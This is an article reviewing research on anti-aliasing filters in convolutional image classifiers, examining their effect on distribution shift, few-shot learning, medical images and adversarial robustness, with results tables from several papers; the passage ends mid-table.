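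| ResNet-50, 90 epochs | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filters | 76.7 | 64.6 | 24.4 |
| BlurPool | 77.2 | 65.0 | 24.1 |
| Filters before the nonlinearity | 77.5 | 65.2 | 25.2 |

Vasconcelos and colleagues compared matched networks with and without their filters, so the baseline problem does not arise. There is no sign that the filters help more on newly collected images. They added 0.6 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, slightly less than the 0.8 they added on ImageNet. Accuracy fell between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 by 12.1 points without the filters and 12.3 with them.

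Vasconcelos and colleagues' network gained 0.8 points on ImageNet-R, the same as on ImageNet. Zhang's BlurPool gained 0.5 points on ImageNet but lost 0.3 on ImageNet-R. Vasconcelos and colleagues speculate that their network did better because renditions contain many high-frequency patterns. BlurPool might lose some of these patterns because it blurs straight after the nonlinearity. But the 0.3-point loss is weak evidence of harm, because with 30,000 images in ImageNet-R, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.25 points.

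Vasconcelos and colleagues found that combining data augmentation with filters again improved accuracy on both datasets more than using either alone.

Zou and colleagues also tested their ResNet-101 networks on video frames without further training. They used three random frames from each of the 1,315 validation videos in ImageNet VID. The dataset's 30 broad classes correspond to 284 ImageNet classes. A frame can show several objects, and they counted a prediction as correct if it matched any of them.

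| Filter in ResNet-101 | ImageNet (%) | Shift consistency (%) | Video frames (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | 90.6 | 67.6 |
| Fixed 3-by-3 blur | 78.4 | 91.6 | 68.8 |
| Fixed 5-by-5 blur | 77.7 | 91.8 | 67.0 |
| Adaptive 3-by-3 filter | 79.0 | 91.8 | 69.9 |
| Adaptive 5-by-5 filter | 78.6 | 92.2 | 69.1 |

The fixed 3-by-3 blur raised accuracy on video frames by 1.2 points, and the adaptive filter of the same size raised it by 2.3 points. Zou and colleagues suggest that the filtered networks generalise better because they are less sensitive to shifts, since successive video frames are much like shifted copies of one image.

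In the paper's own results, accuracy on video frames follows clean accuracy more closely than shift consistency. The two versions with the lowest clean accuracy, 77.7 percent, are also the least accurate on the frames, and the other three rank in the same order on both measures. The fixed 5-by-5 blur and the adaptive 3-by-3 filter have the same shift consistency, 91.8 percent, but their accuracy on the frames differs by 2.9 points. The fixed blur is less accurate on the frames than no filter.

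The gains on frames are somewhat larger than those on ImageNet, but the test is small. Three frames from one video usually show the same object, so the 3,945 frames carry less information than the same number of independent images. If every three frames counted as one independent image, there would be 1,315 images and the sampling error would be about 1.3 points. The differences between networks have a smaller error because all the networks classified the same frames, but it is still uncertain whether the gains on frames exceed those on ImageNet when the gap is only half a point or a point.

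### Few-shot learning on Meta-Dataset

Vasconcelos and colleagues report their most impressive result on Meta-Dataset, a benchmark for few-shot learning. In each test, a system has to classify images from classes it has not seen before, after receiving a handful of labelled examples from them. The images come from very different sources and include photographs of birds and fungi, handwritten characters and traffic signs.

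Vasconcelos and colleagues modified SUR, an existing method that trains eight ResNet-18 networks, one for each training source, and combines their features to suit each new task. The modified system had the best average rank among methods that use all the training sources, 1.65 against 2.40 for the next best. Its average accuracy was 74.80 percent, compared with 71.05 percent for the original SUR.

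That system also used GELU, a smooth nonlinearity, in place of ReLU. GELU alone raised the average from 71.05 to 72.62 percent, which is over 40 percent of the total gain. A smooth nonlinearity may reduce aliasing, but it also changes training in ways unrelated to sampling.

With the ordinary ReLU, the networks with three-weight filters scored 73.02 percent and those with five-weight filters scored 73.48 percent. These scores still do not isolate the effect of the filters, because all the anti-aliased networks also used a stride of 1 instead of 2 in the first convolution. This change removes one subsampling step, which prevents aliasing there but also gives the later layers larger, more detailed feature maps and requires more computation.

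The change of stride could account for most of the gain. In a separate test on validation tasks, changing the stride without adding filters raised the average accuracy of the eight networks from 75.27 to 77.86 percent. This 2.6-point gain is slightly larger than the 2.0 to 2.4 points that the stride and filters together added in the main test. The two tests use different tasks, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a large effect from the filters seems unlikely.

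Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret the benefit of the smaller stride as evidence about aliasing. SUR resizes every image to 84 by 84 pixels, and sources with large photographs gained most from the smaller stride. Accuracy rose by 5.1 points for fungi and 4.5 for birds, but only by 0.7 for simple line drawings, and it fell by 0.2 for handwritten characters. A heavily shrunken photograph has more detail per pixel, so more of it can alias. More detail can also be lost when a layer discards three quarters of its positions, whether or not a filter is applied first.

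These results give little support to the idea that anti-aliasing helps most on unfamiliar data. Together, the filters and the smaller stride raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.7 points on the eight sources used in training and by 1.0 to 2.0 points on the five others. With three-weight filters, accuracy fell slightly on traffic signs, handwritten digits and MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes, but rose by almost four points on the two CIFAR datasets.

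### Medical images

Medical images vary in resolution, noise and compression between scanners and hospitals, so anti-aliasing might be valuable in medicine if it protects networks against such changes. The 2025 evidence, however, is mostly about cleaner visual explanations of diagnoses. The networks in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* produce a map of the image regions that contributed to each diagnosis. Without anti-aliasing filters, strided convolutions leave grid patterns in these maps.

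The study fine-tuned networks on two sets of chest X-rays, using three random seeds and five splits of the data. For a large ConvNeXt on the pneumonia task, the overlap between the maps and the regions marked by radiologists was 1.4 percent without filters, 2.1 percent with BlurPool and 2.0 percent with ASAP. The filters produced a statistically significant increase in overlap for every combination of network and dataset, but it stayed low.

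Anti-aliasing filters did not improve diagnostic accuracy. The same network scored 79.4 percent without filters, 79.1 with BlurPool and 79.3 with ASAP. On a harder task with 14 possible findings, it detected 44.8 percent of true findings without filters, 40.7 with BlurPool and 31.5 with ASAP. The test images came from the same two datasets as the training images and had no added corruption, so robustness to a new hospital or scanner remains untested.

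## The argument that adversarial attacks exploit aliasing

Unlike a common corruption, an adversarial attack is tailored to one network, so if unfiltered subsampling is a weakness, an attack should find it. Two papers argue that attacks do. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, describe the mechanism most fully, and Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Aliasing and adversarial robust generalization of CNNs*, supply the measurements. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

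1. Subsampling without a filter turns fine patterns that people cannot see into coarse ones.
2. Adversarial attacks contain such fine patterns.
3. The networks that these attacks fool do alias.
4. Networks that resist attacks alias less.
5. Therefore, aliasing causes part of the vulnerability.

The conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how well other explanations fit the same facts. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba say that aliasing is partly responsible, while Grabinski and colleagues suggest that it is one of the main underlying factors. Ribeiro and Schön's measurements already support the third premise, though attacking their network barely changed how much it aliased.

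### A pattern that subsampling makes coarse

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba illustrate the mechanism with a toy system that computes the horizontal gradient of an image and keeps every second row and column. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 16/255 and concentrates on the pixels that remain after subsampling. The attacker is free to set the discarded pixels to make the change harder to see. The altered image looks the same as the original to a person, but the system's output is completely different.

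A single row of numbers shows why. Take a flat row in which every value is c, and add a pattern that alternates between +e and −e:

c + e, c − e, c + e, c − e, …

Keeping every second value gives c + e, c + e, and so on, which shifts the whole output by e, as if the row were brighter. In the aliasing formula, the pattern is a wave of frequency π that folds onto frequency zero. The [1,2,1]/4 filter removes the pattern because at each position it computes (−e + 2e − e)/4 = 0.

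But the attacker doesn't need the pattern that the filter blocks. Adding e to every value also moves the output by e, and the filter leaves that change intact, since (e + 2e + e)/4 = e. Both changes have the same L-infinity norm. At the usual bounds, the uniform change isn't much easier to see either, since it only brightens the image slightly.

More generally, the most that an L-infinity attack of size e can move one output of a filter with weights w is

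e · Σ |w|

If an attacker can change each input value by at most e, a filter whose weights are positive and add up to one limits the change in each output value to e, the same as with no filter. An ideal low-pass filter allows a larger change. Its weights follow a sinc function, so some are negative, and the absolute values of the seven central weights already add up to 1.35. An attacker who matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight can therefore change the output by at least 1.35e.

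Anti-aliasing filters do help under an L2 bound. With no filter and a stride of 2 in both directions, the attacker can put the whole perturbation on the quarter of positions that subsampling keeps, and the output changes by the perturbation's full L2 size. An ideal filter passes only low-frequency patterns, which have equal energy on each of the four grids that subsampling might keep. A quarter of the energy therefore remains, which is half the L2 size, so the attacker needs a perturbation twice as large to change the output by the same amount.

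The small [1,2,1]/4 filter gives the same protection in this worst case, although it leaks. Along one axis, the largest share of the perturbation's energy that can reach output frequency ω is

½ [ 1 + 1 ] = 1 without a filter, and ½ [ cos⁴(ω/4) + sin⁴(ω/4) ] ≤ ½ with it.

Two axes give a quarter of the energy, as with the ideal filter.

For a stride of s in both directions, the ideal filter makes the required L2 size of the perturbation s times larger, so unfiltered shrinking by a large factor is much more dangerous than an unfiltered stride of 2. Grabinski and colleagues cite a 2017 attack by Xiao and colleagues on the resizing step before the network. Xiao and colleagues hid a second image inside a large photograph, and only the hidden image remained after software shrank the photograph to the network's input size. Subsampling is clearly the weakness in this case, but the attack depends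 on shrinking an image far more than one layer of a network does.

These calculations cover one channel and one linear stage. Later layers can rescale their input, so if training makes one amplify a faint slow pattern until it determines the label, an attacker can use that pattern with or without a filter. When a layer has several channels, aliasing in one can also cancel aliasing in another. Haider and colleagues connect the aliasing that remains in a whole layer to its numerical stability, meaning how far the layer can stretch or shrink its input, and note that poor stability can make a network vulnerable to attack. A filter may therefore add little to a layer whose channels already cancel each other's aliases.

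### The frequencies that attacks use

Adversarial perturbations often look like fine noise, and *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that perturbations against an ordinarily trained network contained more high-frequency energy than natural images do. However, their energy was spread evenly over all frequencies. Three quarters of a two-dimensional spectrum lies above the limit for stride 2, so any evenly spread perturbation has three quarters of its energy there. This is true even of random noise, which is a far weaker attack, so the presence of fine patterns is poor evidence that an attack depends on them. The network was also vulnerable to worst-case changes at every frequency except perhaps the very lowest, so the paper argued that removing high frequencies, for example with JPEG compression, would probably not stop attacks.

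The frequencies that attacks exploit also depend on the images. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues attacked networks and measured which perturbation frequencies affected the output most. These were high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and on TinyImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel images, even without adversarial training. They call the view that attacks rely on high frequencies a misconception and trace it to experiments centred on CIFAR-10. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also found that an ordinarily trained vision transformer on ImageNet depended less on high frequencies than the corresponding CIFAR-10 model did.

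Some of an adversarial perturbation's frequency spectrum comes from the way the attack works. Maiya and colleagues point out that taking the sign of the gradient, as L-infinity attacks do, creates high frequencies from low ones. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) instead builds perturbations with the decoder of an image generator. Their energy lies close to frequency zero, and they still transfer well between network architectures. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), PGD attacks on models that process both images and text succeeded whether they were confined to low frequencies or to high ones.

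Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, directly tested whether a network that ignores fine detail resists attack. They trained ResNet-18 on images with the upper half of the frequency range removed in each direction, leaving exactly the frequencies an image can keep after a stride of 2. The table gives accuracy on unmodified images and then under a 20-step PGD attack.

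| Training of ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 94.4 / 0.0 | 75.0 / 0.0 | 60.5 / 0.0 |
| Low-frequency images only | 92.0 / 0.05 | 67.9 / 0.0 | 55.8 / 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 82.0 / 51.7 | 54.2 / 27.8 | 46.6 / 23.3 |

Training a network on low frequencies gave it almost no robustness. The perturbations moved to low frequencies, where the network was now sensitive. Huang and colleagues conclude that an attacker with full knowledge of a network adapts the attack to the frequencies the network uses.

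This rules out the simple claim that attacks need fine patterns in the image, but not aliasing deeper in the network. The 18-layer ResNets used on CIFAR-10 usually halve their feature maps three times, from 32 by 32 to 4 by 4, and a 4-by-4 map can hold at most two cycles across the image. A pattern coarse enough to avoid aliasing at the first halving may still alias at the third, and nonlinearities create new frequencies along the way. A perturbation's spectrum in the image is therefore weak evidence for or against aliasing inside the network.

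### Aliasing in adversarially trained networks

Grabinski and colleagues looked inside the networks instead. For each strided convolution, they computed an aliasing measure in four steps:

1. Apply the convolution at every position, take the Fourier transform, and keep only the frequencies that the half-size map can represent.
2. Apply the same convolution with its actual stride of 2 and take the Fourier transform.
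3. Subtract one spectrum from the other and add up the absolute values of the differences.
4. Average the totals over the K feature maps.

As a formula,

AM = (1/K) Σ_k ‖F_free,k − F_stride,k‖₁

where F_free is the alias-free spectrum and F_stride the actual one. Their difference is the sum of the three aliased pieces of the spectrum, so the measure is zero if nothing aliases.

They applied the measure to two kinds of network on CIFAR-10, the 28-layer Wide-ResNet-28-10 and PreAct-ResNet-18. The adversarially trained versions came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores networks with AutoAttack. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network of each kind and also used RobustBench's ordinary Wide-ResNet baseline.

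The adversarially trained Wide-ResNets aliased less than ordinary ones at all four places where these networks subsample. The correlations between aliasing and robust accuracy were −0.87 and −0.77 at the strided convolutions and −0.97 and −0.91 at the strided skip connections. PreAct-ResNet-18 showed a similar pattern the first two times it halved the resolution, but at the third, robust and ordinary networks aliased about equally.

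These correlations look stronger than they are because the networks form two groups, ordinary and adversarially trained. The ordinary networks all have zero robust accuracy, and most of the correlation comes from the gap between the groups. Any other property that differs between the groups would correlate with robustness almost as well. The two ordinary Wide-ResNets also aliased by different amounts but were equally robust.

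Among the robust networks that Grabinski and colleagues trained themselves, less aliasing was not associated with more robustness. The table shows PreAct-ResNet-18 after ordinary training and after three kinds of adversarial training. "Free" training saves time by using each gradient to update both the attack and the weights.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Aliasing at the first halving |
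|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 0.0 | 12.1 |
| PGD | 85.1 | 56.4 | 6.3 |
| Free | 83.9 | 48.1 | 5.6 |
| Recipe of Rice and colleagues | 84.6 | 46.7 | 4.0 |

The most robust of the three adversarially trained networks aliased the most. Three networks are too few to show that more robust networks generally alias more, but these results don't support the expected trend of more robust networks aliasing less.

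*Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules* (Grabinski, 2025) adds a comparison of three ways of downsampling in one small network on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. It tests each with three random seeds and an L-infinity bound of 0.3. After ordinary training, robust accuracy was zero in every case.

| Downsampling | Aliasing, ordinary training | Aliasing, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training (%) |
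|---|---|---|---|
| Strided convolution | 8.9 ± 2.2 | 9.2 ± 5.4 | 55.0 ± 39.0 |
| Max-pooling | 29.1 ± 2.1 | 11.5 ± 1.0 | 25.1 ± 10.2 |
| Average pooling | 18.5 ± 1.0 | 16.8 ± 2.1 | 55.9 ± 35.6 |

Adversarial training clearly reduced aliasing only in the max-pooling network. With strided convolutions, average robust accuracy rose from 0 to 55 percent while aliasing stayed about the same. The ordinarily trained network with strided convolutions had the lowest aliasing in the table but no robustness, so low aliasing is evidently not enough to make a network robust. The robust accuracies vary enormously between seeds, probably because adversarial training failed in some runs, so the averages are rough.

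Another problem is that the measure adds up the aliased content without dividing by the size of the feature map's spectrum, so a layer with weaker output gets a lower score even if the same fraction of its output is aliased. For example, halving the weights of a convolution halves its score, but if a normalisation layer follows, it undoes the change and the network behaves exactly as before. A lower score for adversarially trained networks may therefore mean that a smaller fraction of their output is aliased, or only that their output is weaker. Dividing the aliased content by the total would distinguish the two. Grabinski mentions a different limitation, that the sharp cut used to construct the alias-free spectrum can itself introduce ringing.

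### Cause, effect or by-product

Suppose that robust networks really do alias less in relative terms. The correlation would still fit three accounts.

- Aliasing causes vulnerability. It gives attacks a way to turn fine changes into coarse ones, and adversarial training closes it off.
- Robustness reduces aliasing. Adversarial training makes a network ignore small changes of all kinds, so less fast variation reaches the strided layers and there is less to alias.
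- Smoother filters do both. They weaken the network's response to fine perturbations, and as a by-product they leave less to alias. Aliasing itself then does no harm.

The results at the skip connections favour the last two accounts over Grabinski and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial training encourages networks to learn to downsample properly. The strongest correlations were at the strided skip connections, whose 1-by-1 kernels cannot blur. If aliasing falls there, the cause must usually be earlier in the network, in feature maps that arrive smoother or smaller, although the kernels could also combine channels so that their fast waves cancel. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that found smooth kernels in the first layer of robust networks, well before most of the subsampling.

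*Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) directly smoothed the random spatial filters in its networks, which made the trained networks significantly more robust to FGSM. Smoother filters can therefore contribute to robustness without adversarial training, at least against a weak one-step attack. But they also reduce aliasing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the smoothness itself or the reduced aliasing caused the improvement.

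*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a study of a related question, shows that a correlation of this kind can be badly misleading. The study examined seven networks trained to match activity in different areas of the human visual cortex, along with four controls. Networks matched to higher areas were more robust and more sensitive to a band of middle frequencies, between 28 and 56 cycles per image. The rank correlation between this sensitivity and the gain in robustness was 0.98.

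Shao and colleagues trained networks to rely on that band directly. Robustness did not improve and sometimes fell. Steering networks towards low frequencies gave modest gains, even though it changed their frequency use far more than matching brain activity had. They conclude that the frequency shift probably accompanies robust representations but is not the main reason for their robustness. Reduced aliasing in adversarially trained networks could likewise accompany robustness without being its main cause, and the correlations Grabinski and colleagues report are no stronger than the one that did not hold up in these experiments. Adding filters to otherwise identical networks is a better test, although the outcome depends heavily on the strength of the attack.

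### Other explanations of adversarial examples

Networks that never subsample have adversarial examples too. Grabinski trained a small fully connected network on MNIST that classified 97.7 percent of clean images correctly and none under attack. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a general result for convolutional networks with random weights, smooth nonlinearities and a fixed number of layers, none of which subsamples. With high probability, a single gradient step finds an adversarial example at an L2 distance of order

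‖x‖ / √d

from a typical input x with d values, which is essentially the smallest distance possible. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. The theorem does not cover trained networks, but it shows that convolutional networks can be extremely fragile without any aliasing from strides. Aliasing can therefore be at most one contributor among several.

There are other explanations for why many attacks look like noise. *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024) attributes high-frequency adversarial examples to convolution itself, which applies the same small kernels at every position. In Grabinski's MNIST images, perturbations against the convolutional network were fine-grained and spread over the whole image, while those against the fully connected network were blocky and centred on the digit. This difference fits the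 convolution and aliasing explanations equally well, because the two networks differ in both convolution and subsampling.

**Superposition.** Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. The features then have to share directions in the space of activations, so activating one slightly activates others. If a target feature overlaps feature i by ε_i, and an attacker raises each feature i by δ_i, the target rises by

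Σ_i δ_i ε_i

If 100 features each overlap the target by 0.1, raising each feature by 0.1 raises the target by 1. Such an attack looks like noise because the features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

In toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units, Gorton and Lewis found that networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They had no way to control superposition in a real network, so in ResNet-18 they could test only whether adversarial training reduces it, using an indirect measure. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) adds that the geometry of the overlaps between features predicts the direction of successful PGD attacks.

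Superposition and aliasing can both contribute to adversarial vulnerability, and both involve interference between overlapping signals. Waves that become identical after subsampling overlap completely, so an attacker can increase the apparent strength of one by adding another. The architecture imposes this interference, while superposition arises from what the network learns. If learned overlaps already account for most successful attacks, removing aliasing will help little.

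**High-dimensional class regions.** Several older results explain adversarial examples by geometry alone. As *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) recounts, Gilmer and colleagues showed that for data on concentric high-dimensional spheres, adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier. Later proofs extended this to other widely spread distributions, but adversarial examples are not inevitable if each class occupies a sufficiently small region. Where one of these proofs applies, no downsampling layer can eliminate adversarial examples.

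Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the regions that networks assign to each class. They sampled images to which a network gave a class more than 90 percent probability, most of which look like noise to a person. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the region for a class extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of a class vary in only about 20. A region that fills so much of the space lies close to every image. In their toy model, where the region is an ellipsoid of dimension d and effective radius R in a space of dimension D, the expected squared distance from a random image is about

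(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

and it falls from roughly 500 to 50 as d approaches D. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust.

This hypothesis describes the shape of a network's decisions but does not specify which layers produce that shape, so aliasing could be one of the causes. However, removing aliasing does not necessarily lower the dimension. Suppose a network applied an ideal filter and a stride of 2 directly to a CIFAR-10 image. It would ignore 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, and the region for every class would extend through all of the ignored dimensions. Judged by dimension alone, the network would seem very vulnerable, but an attacker would gain nothing from moving an image along directions that the network ignores.

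## Robustness to attack without adversarial training

The most direct way to test whether aliasing makes networks vulnerable to attack is to remove it and change nothing else. In 2022, Grabinski and colleagues trained two 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, one with the usual downsampling and one with FLC pooling, which adds no aliasing. They then attacked both networks.

| Attack | Usual downsampling (%) | FLC pooling (%) |
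|---|---|---|
| None | 95.08 | 94.66 |
| FGSM, L-infinity, 8/255 | 34.08 | 34.65 |
| PGD, L-infinity, 1/255 | 7.15 | 10.00 |
| PGD, L2, 0.5 | 6.68 | 11.27 |

Even at 1/255, PGD fooled the FLC network on 89 percent of the images it otherwise classified correctly. Because gains like these were small, Grabinski and colleagues concluded that removing aliasing is not enough by itself. They attributed the remaining weakness to the very high dimension of the space in which networks separate classes, and recommended combining FLC pooling with adversarial training. The gain was larger under the L2 bound, which is consistent with the calculations for a single strided layer.

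The table also shows that FGSM can overstate robustness. The unfiltered network scored 34.08 percent under FGSM at 8/255, but its true robust accuracy there cannot exceed the 7.15 percent measured at 1/255, because every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255.

### One-step attacks and ASAP

FGSM's single step works well if the loss keeps rising in the same direction up to the bound. In a trained network, the best direction usually changes along the way, and one long step can pass over nearby images that the network misclassifies.

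Filters may make FGSM even less reliable. Maiya and colleagues pointed out that taking the sign of the gradient adds high frequencies to the perturbation. A network that filters its feature maps removes some of these frequencies, so part of FGSM's perturbation budget may be wasted. Accuracy under FGSM would then rise even if a better attack still succeeded.

The ImageNet results for ASAP, which adds a light blur to FLC pooling, fit this explanation. In 2023 Grabinski and colleagues attacked normally trained networks with FGSM and APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, at an L-infinity bound of 1/255.

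| Network on ImageNet | FGSM, unfiltered (%) | FGSM, ASAP (%) | APGD, unfiltered (%) | APGD, ASAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.20 | 36.44 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 36.00 | 57.72 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-101 | 38.66 | 59.56 | 0.04 | 1.32 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 37.74 | 53.43 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 14.29 | 25.58 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

ASAP raised ResNet-50's accuracy under FGSM by almost 22 points. Under APGD with the same bound, the network classified about 335 of the 50,000 validation images correctly, up from 35. The paper describes the accuracies under attack as significantly higher than the baselines', but under APGD they rose from almost nothing to about 1 percent at best. FLC pooling gave similar results. The unfiltered networks were again PyTorch's ready-made ones, so even the FGSM gains may partly reflect different training.

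The CIFAR-10 comparison is better controlled, with matched training and five random seeds. The table gives accuracy under APGD.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Unfiltered (%) | FLC pooling (%) | ASAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.49 ± 0.67 | 74.17 ± 0.60 | 75.06 ± 0.76 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 69.36 ± 1.20 | 66.30 ± 0.87 | 71.24 ± 1.86 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 68.75 ± 0.54 | 65.95 ± 1.97 | 67.98 ± 0.90 |
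| MobileNet-v2 | 75.55 ± 0.59 | 77.65 ± 0.53 | 78.24 ± 0.44 |

ASAP raised accuracy by 1.9 to 2.7 points for three of the networks and lowered it by 0.8 points for the fourth. FLC pooling raised it for two networks and lowered it by about 3 points for each of the other two. Both methods remove all the aliasing from downsampling, so if this aliasing were a major weakness, both should have helped consistently.

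The 2023 version of the paper gives no bound on the size of the perturbations in these CIFAR-10 attacks. The bound may have been very small, since the unfiltered PreAct-ResNet-18 scored 68.75 percent, against 7.15 percent for the same type of network under PGD in 2022. The training recipe had also changed to include label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability of about 90 percent instead of 100. Label smoothing affects the gradients that attacks use, though it does so for all three versions of each network.

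Grabinski and colleagues have since made stronger claims about robustness without adversarial training. In the abstract of the September 2025 revision of the ASAP paper, they write that both FLC pooling and ASAP make features more stable, as measured by robustness to corruptions and attacks. Grabinski also concludes in the 2025 dissertation that downsampling without aliasing improves robustness. The 2023 results support these claims only weakly for ASAP and are mixed for FLC pooling.

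### Filtering the nonlinearities

FLC pooling and ASAP leave the high frequencies that a ReLU creates until the next downsampling step. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba also treat the ReLU itself. Their argument starts from polynomials. Squaring a wave of frequency ω creates a wave of frequency 2ω, and a polynomial of degree d raises the highest frequency in a feature map by a factor of at most d. A ReLU is not a polynomial, but if its inputs follow a standard normal distribution, a polynomial of degree four approximates it with a mean squared error below 1 percent:

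ReLU(t) ≈ t/2 − (t⁴ − 18t² − 9) / (24√(2π))

The polynomial creates no aliases if the layer first enlarges the map by a factor U and blurs away everything above 1/L of the frequency range, with U · L at least 4. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba enlarge the map by a factor of two, blur it, apply the ReLU and shrink the map again. They prove that the aliasing from the actual ReLU is at most twice the approximation error. They also blur before every stride, and both before and after the maximum in max-pooling.

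They consider blurring insufficient under attack. An attacker can give a feature map far more high-frequency content than a natural image would, and even a small aliasing error may then be large compared with the slow signal underneath. Their additional remedy, the quantile ReLU, treats the ReLU as a kind of irregular sampling that keeps positive values and discards negative ones, and guarantees that a minimum share survives:

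QReLU_q(Z) = max( Z + max(−Z_q, 0), 0 )

Z is one channel of the feature map, and Z_q is the value below which a share q of the channel's values lie, with q set to 0.4. If Z_q is −0.5, for example, the layer adds 0.5 to every value in the channel and then applies the ordinary ReLU, so at least 60 percent of the values pass through.

They tested VGG-11 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, using FGSM and 20-step PGD attacks at strengths of 2, 4 and 8. For L-infinity attacks, these strengths are evidently in units of 1/255. The table gives the L-infinity PGD results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

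| Defence | Clean (%) | Strength 2 (%) | Strength 4 (%) | Strength 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.63 | 11.73 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Blurring the input image only | 90.80 | 29.66 | 3.97 | 0.03 |
| Anti-aliasing throughout | 87.44 | 61.67 | 25.71 | 5.65 |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.58 | 74.66 | 63.85 | 42.08 |

Anti-aliasing has a large effect against weak attacks. It raised accuracy at strength 2 by 50 points but lowered accuracy on clean images by 6 points. Most of the benefit disappears as attacks get stronger. At strength 8, the usual setting for CIFAR-10, the anti-aliased network classified 5.65 percent of the images correctly, compared with 42.08 percent for the adversarially trained one.

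On TinyImageNet, anti-aliasing reduced clean accuracy more and improved robustness less. ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 66.61 to 48.53 percent and VGG-11's from 54.97 to 39.52. Accuracy under PGD at strength 2 rose from 4.04 to 21.83 percent for ResNet-50 and from 4.23 to 14.01 for VGG-11. Adversarial training was better for both clean accuracy and robustness, giving ResNet-50 55.57 percent on clean images and 45.41 percent under the same attack. However, anti-aliasing usually lengthened training by 10 to 30 percent, compared with 200 to 300 percent for adversarial training.

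Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba write that the anti-aliased network beat adversarial training under L2-bounded FGSM at every strength in three of the four combinations of network and dataset, but their tables show this for only two combinations, both on CIFAR-10. Under PGD, adversarial training beat the anti-aliased network at every strength in all four combinations, for both L2 and L-infinity bounds.

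### How much of the gain comes from removing aliasing

Blurring the input image of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 raised accuracy at strength 2 by 18 points without changing any stride or ReLU in the network. On TinyImageNet the same blur had almost no effect (4.04 and 4.19 percent). This matches Maiya and colleagues' finding that attacks rely on high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but on low to middle ones on TinyImageNet. Much of the CIFAR-10 gain may therefore come from discarding fine detail early, which helps only where the network depended on that detail.

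Experiments on where to place the filters also point to the early layers. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba divided each network into five blocks and anti-aliased only the first few. Anti-aliasing two or three blocks gave the highest or nearly the highest robustness at strength 2 in all cases but one, ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet under PGD. Yet Ribeiro and Schön had found that deep layers alias more than early ones. Grabinski proposes that aliasing harms deep layers less because their information is already compressed and their feature maps need to be sparse. This hypothesis could reconcile the two findings.

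Blurring alone was about as robust as the full method on VGG-11. On ResNet-50 it was much less robust than the full method. Adding the quantile ReLU made up the difference, although the quantile ReLU alone gave only small gains. The ResNet-50 result is weaker evidence about aliasing than it appears, because the quantile ReLU also blocks attacks unrelated to aliasing.

To see this, suppose an attack adds a constant c to a whole channel. If Z_q is negative, the quantile ReLU reduces to max(Z − Z_q, 0). The attack raises Z_q by c as well, and as long as Z_q stays negative,

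max( (Z + c) − (Z_q + c), 0 ) = max( Z − Z_q, 0 )

The output does not change, whereas an ordinary ReLU would pass the shift on. A constant cannot alias, so this protection is separate from anti-aliasing. The layer also leaves more of the signal unclipped, which makes the network closer to linear. Replacing Z_q with a fixed offset for each channel, taken from the training data, could separate these effects. About as many values would stay unclipped, but the layer would no longer cancel the shift.

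### Anti-aliasing combined with PGD adversarial training

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba also combined anti-aliasing in the first two blocks with adversarial training, using L-infinity PGD on batches that were half clean and half attacked. The table shows accuracy after adversarial training, without and with anti-aliasing.

| Network and dataset | Clean (%) | L-infinity PGD, strength 8 (%) | L2 PGD, strength 8 (%) |
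|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 75.35 / 77.62 | 29.90 / 28.90 | 33.74 / 37.07 |
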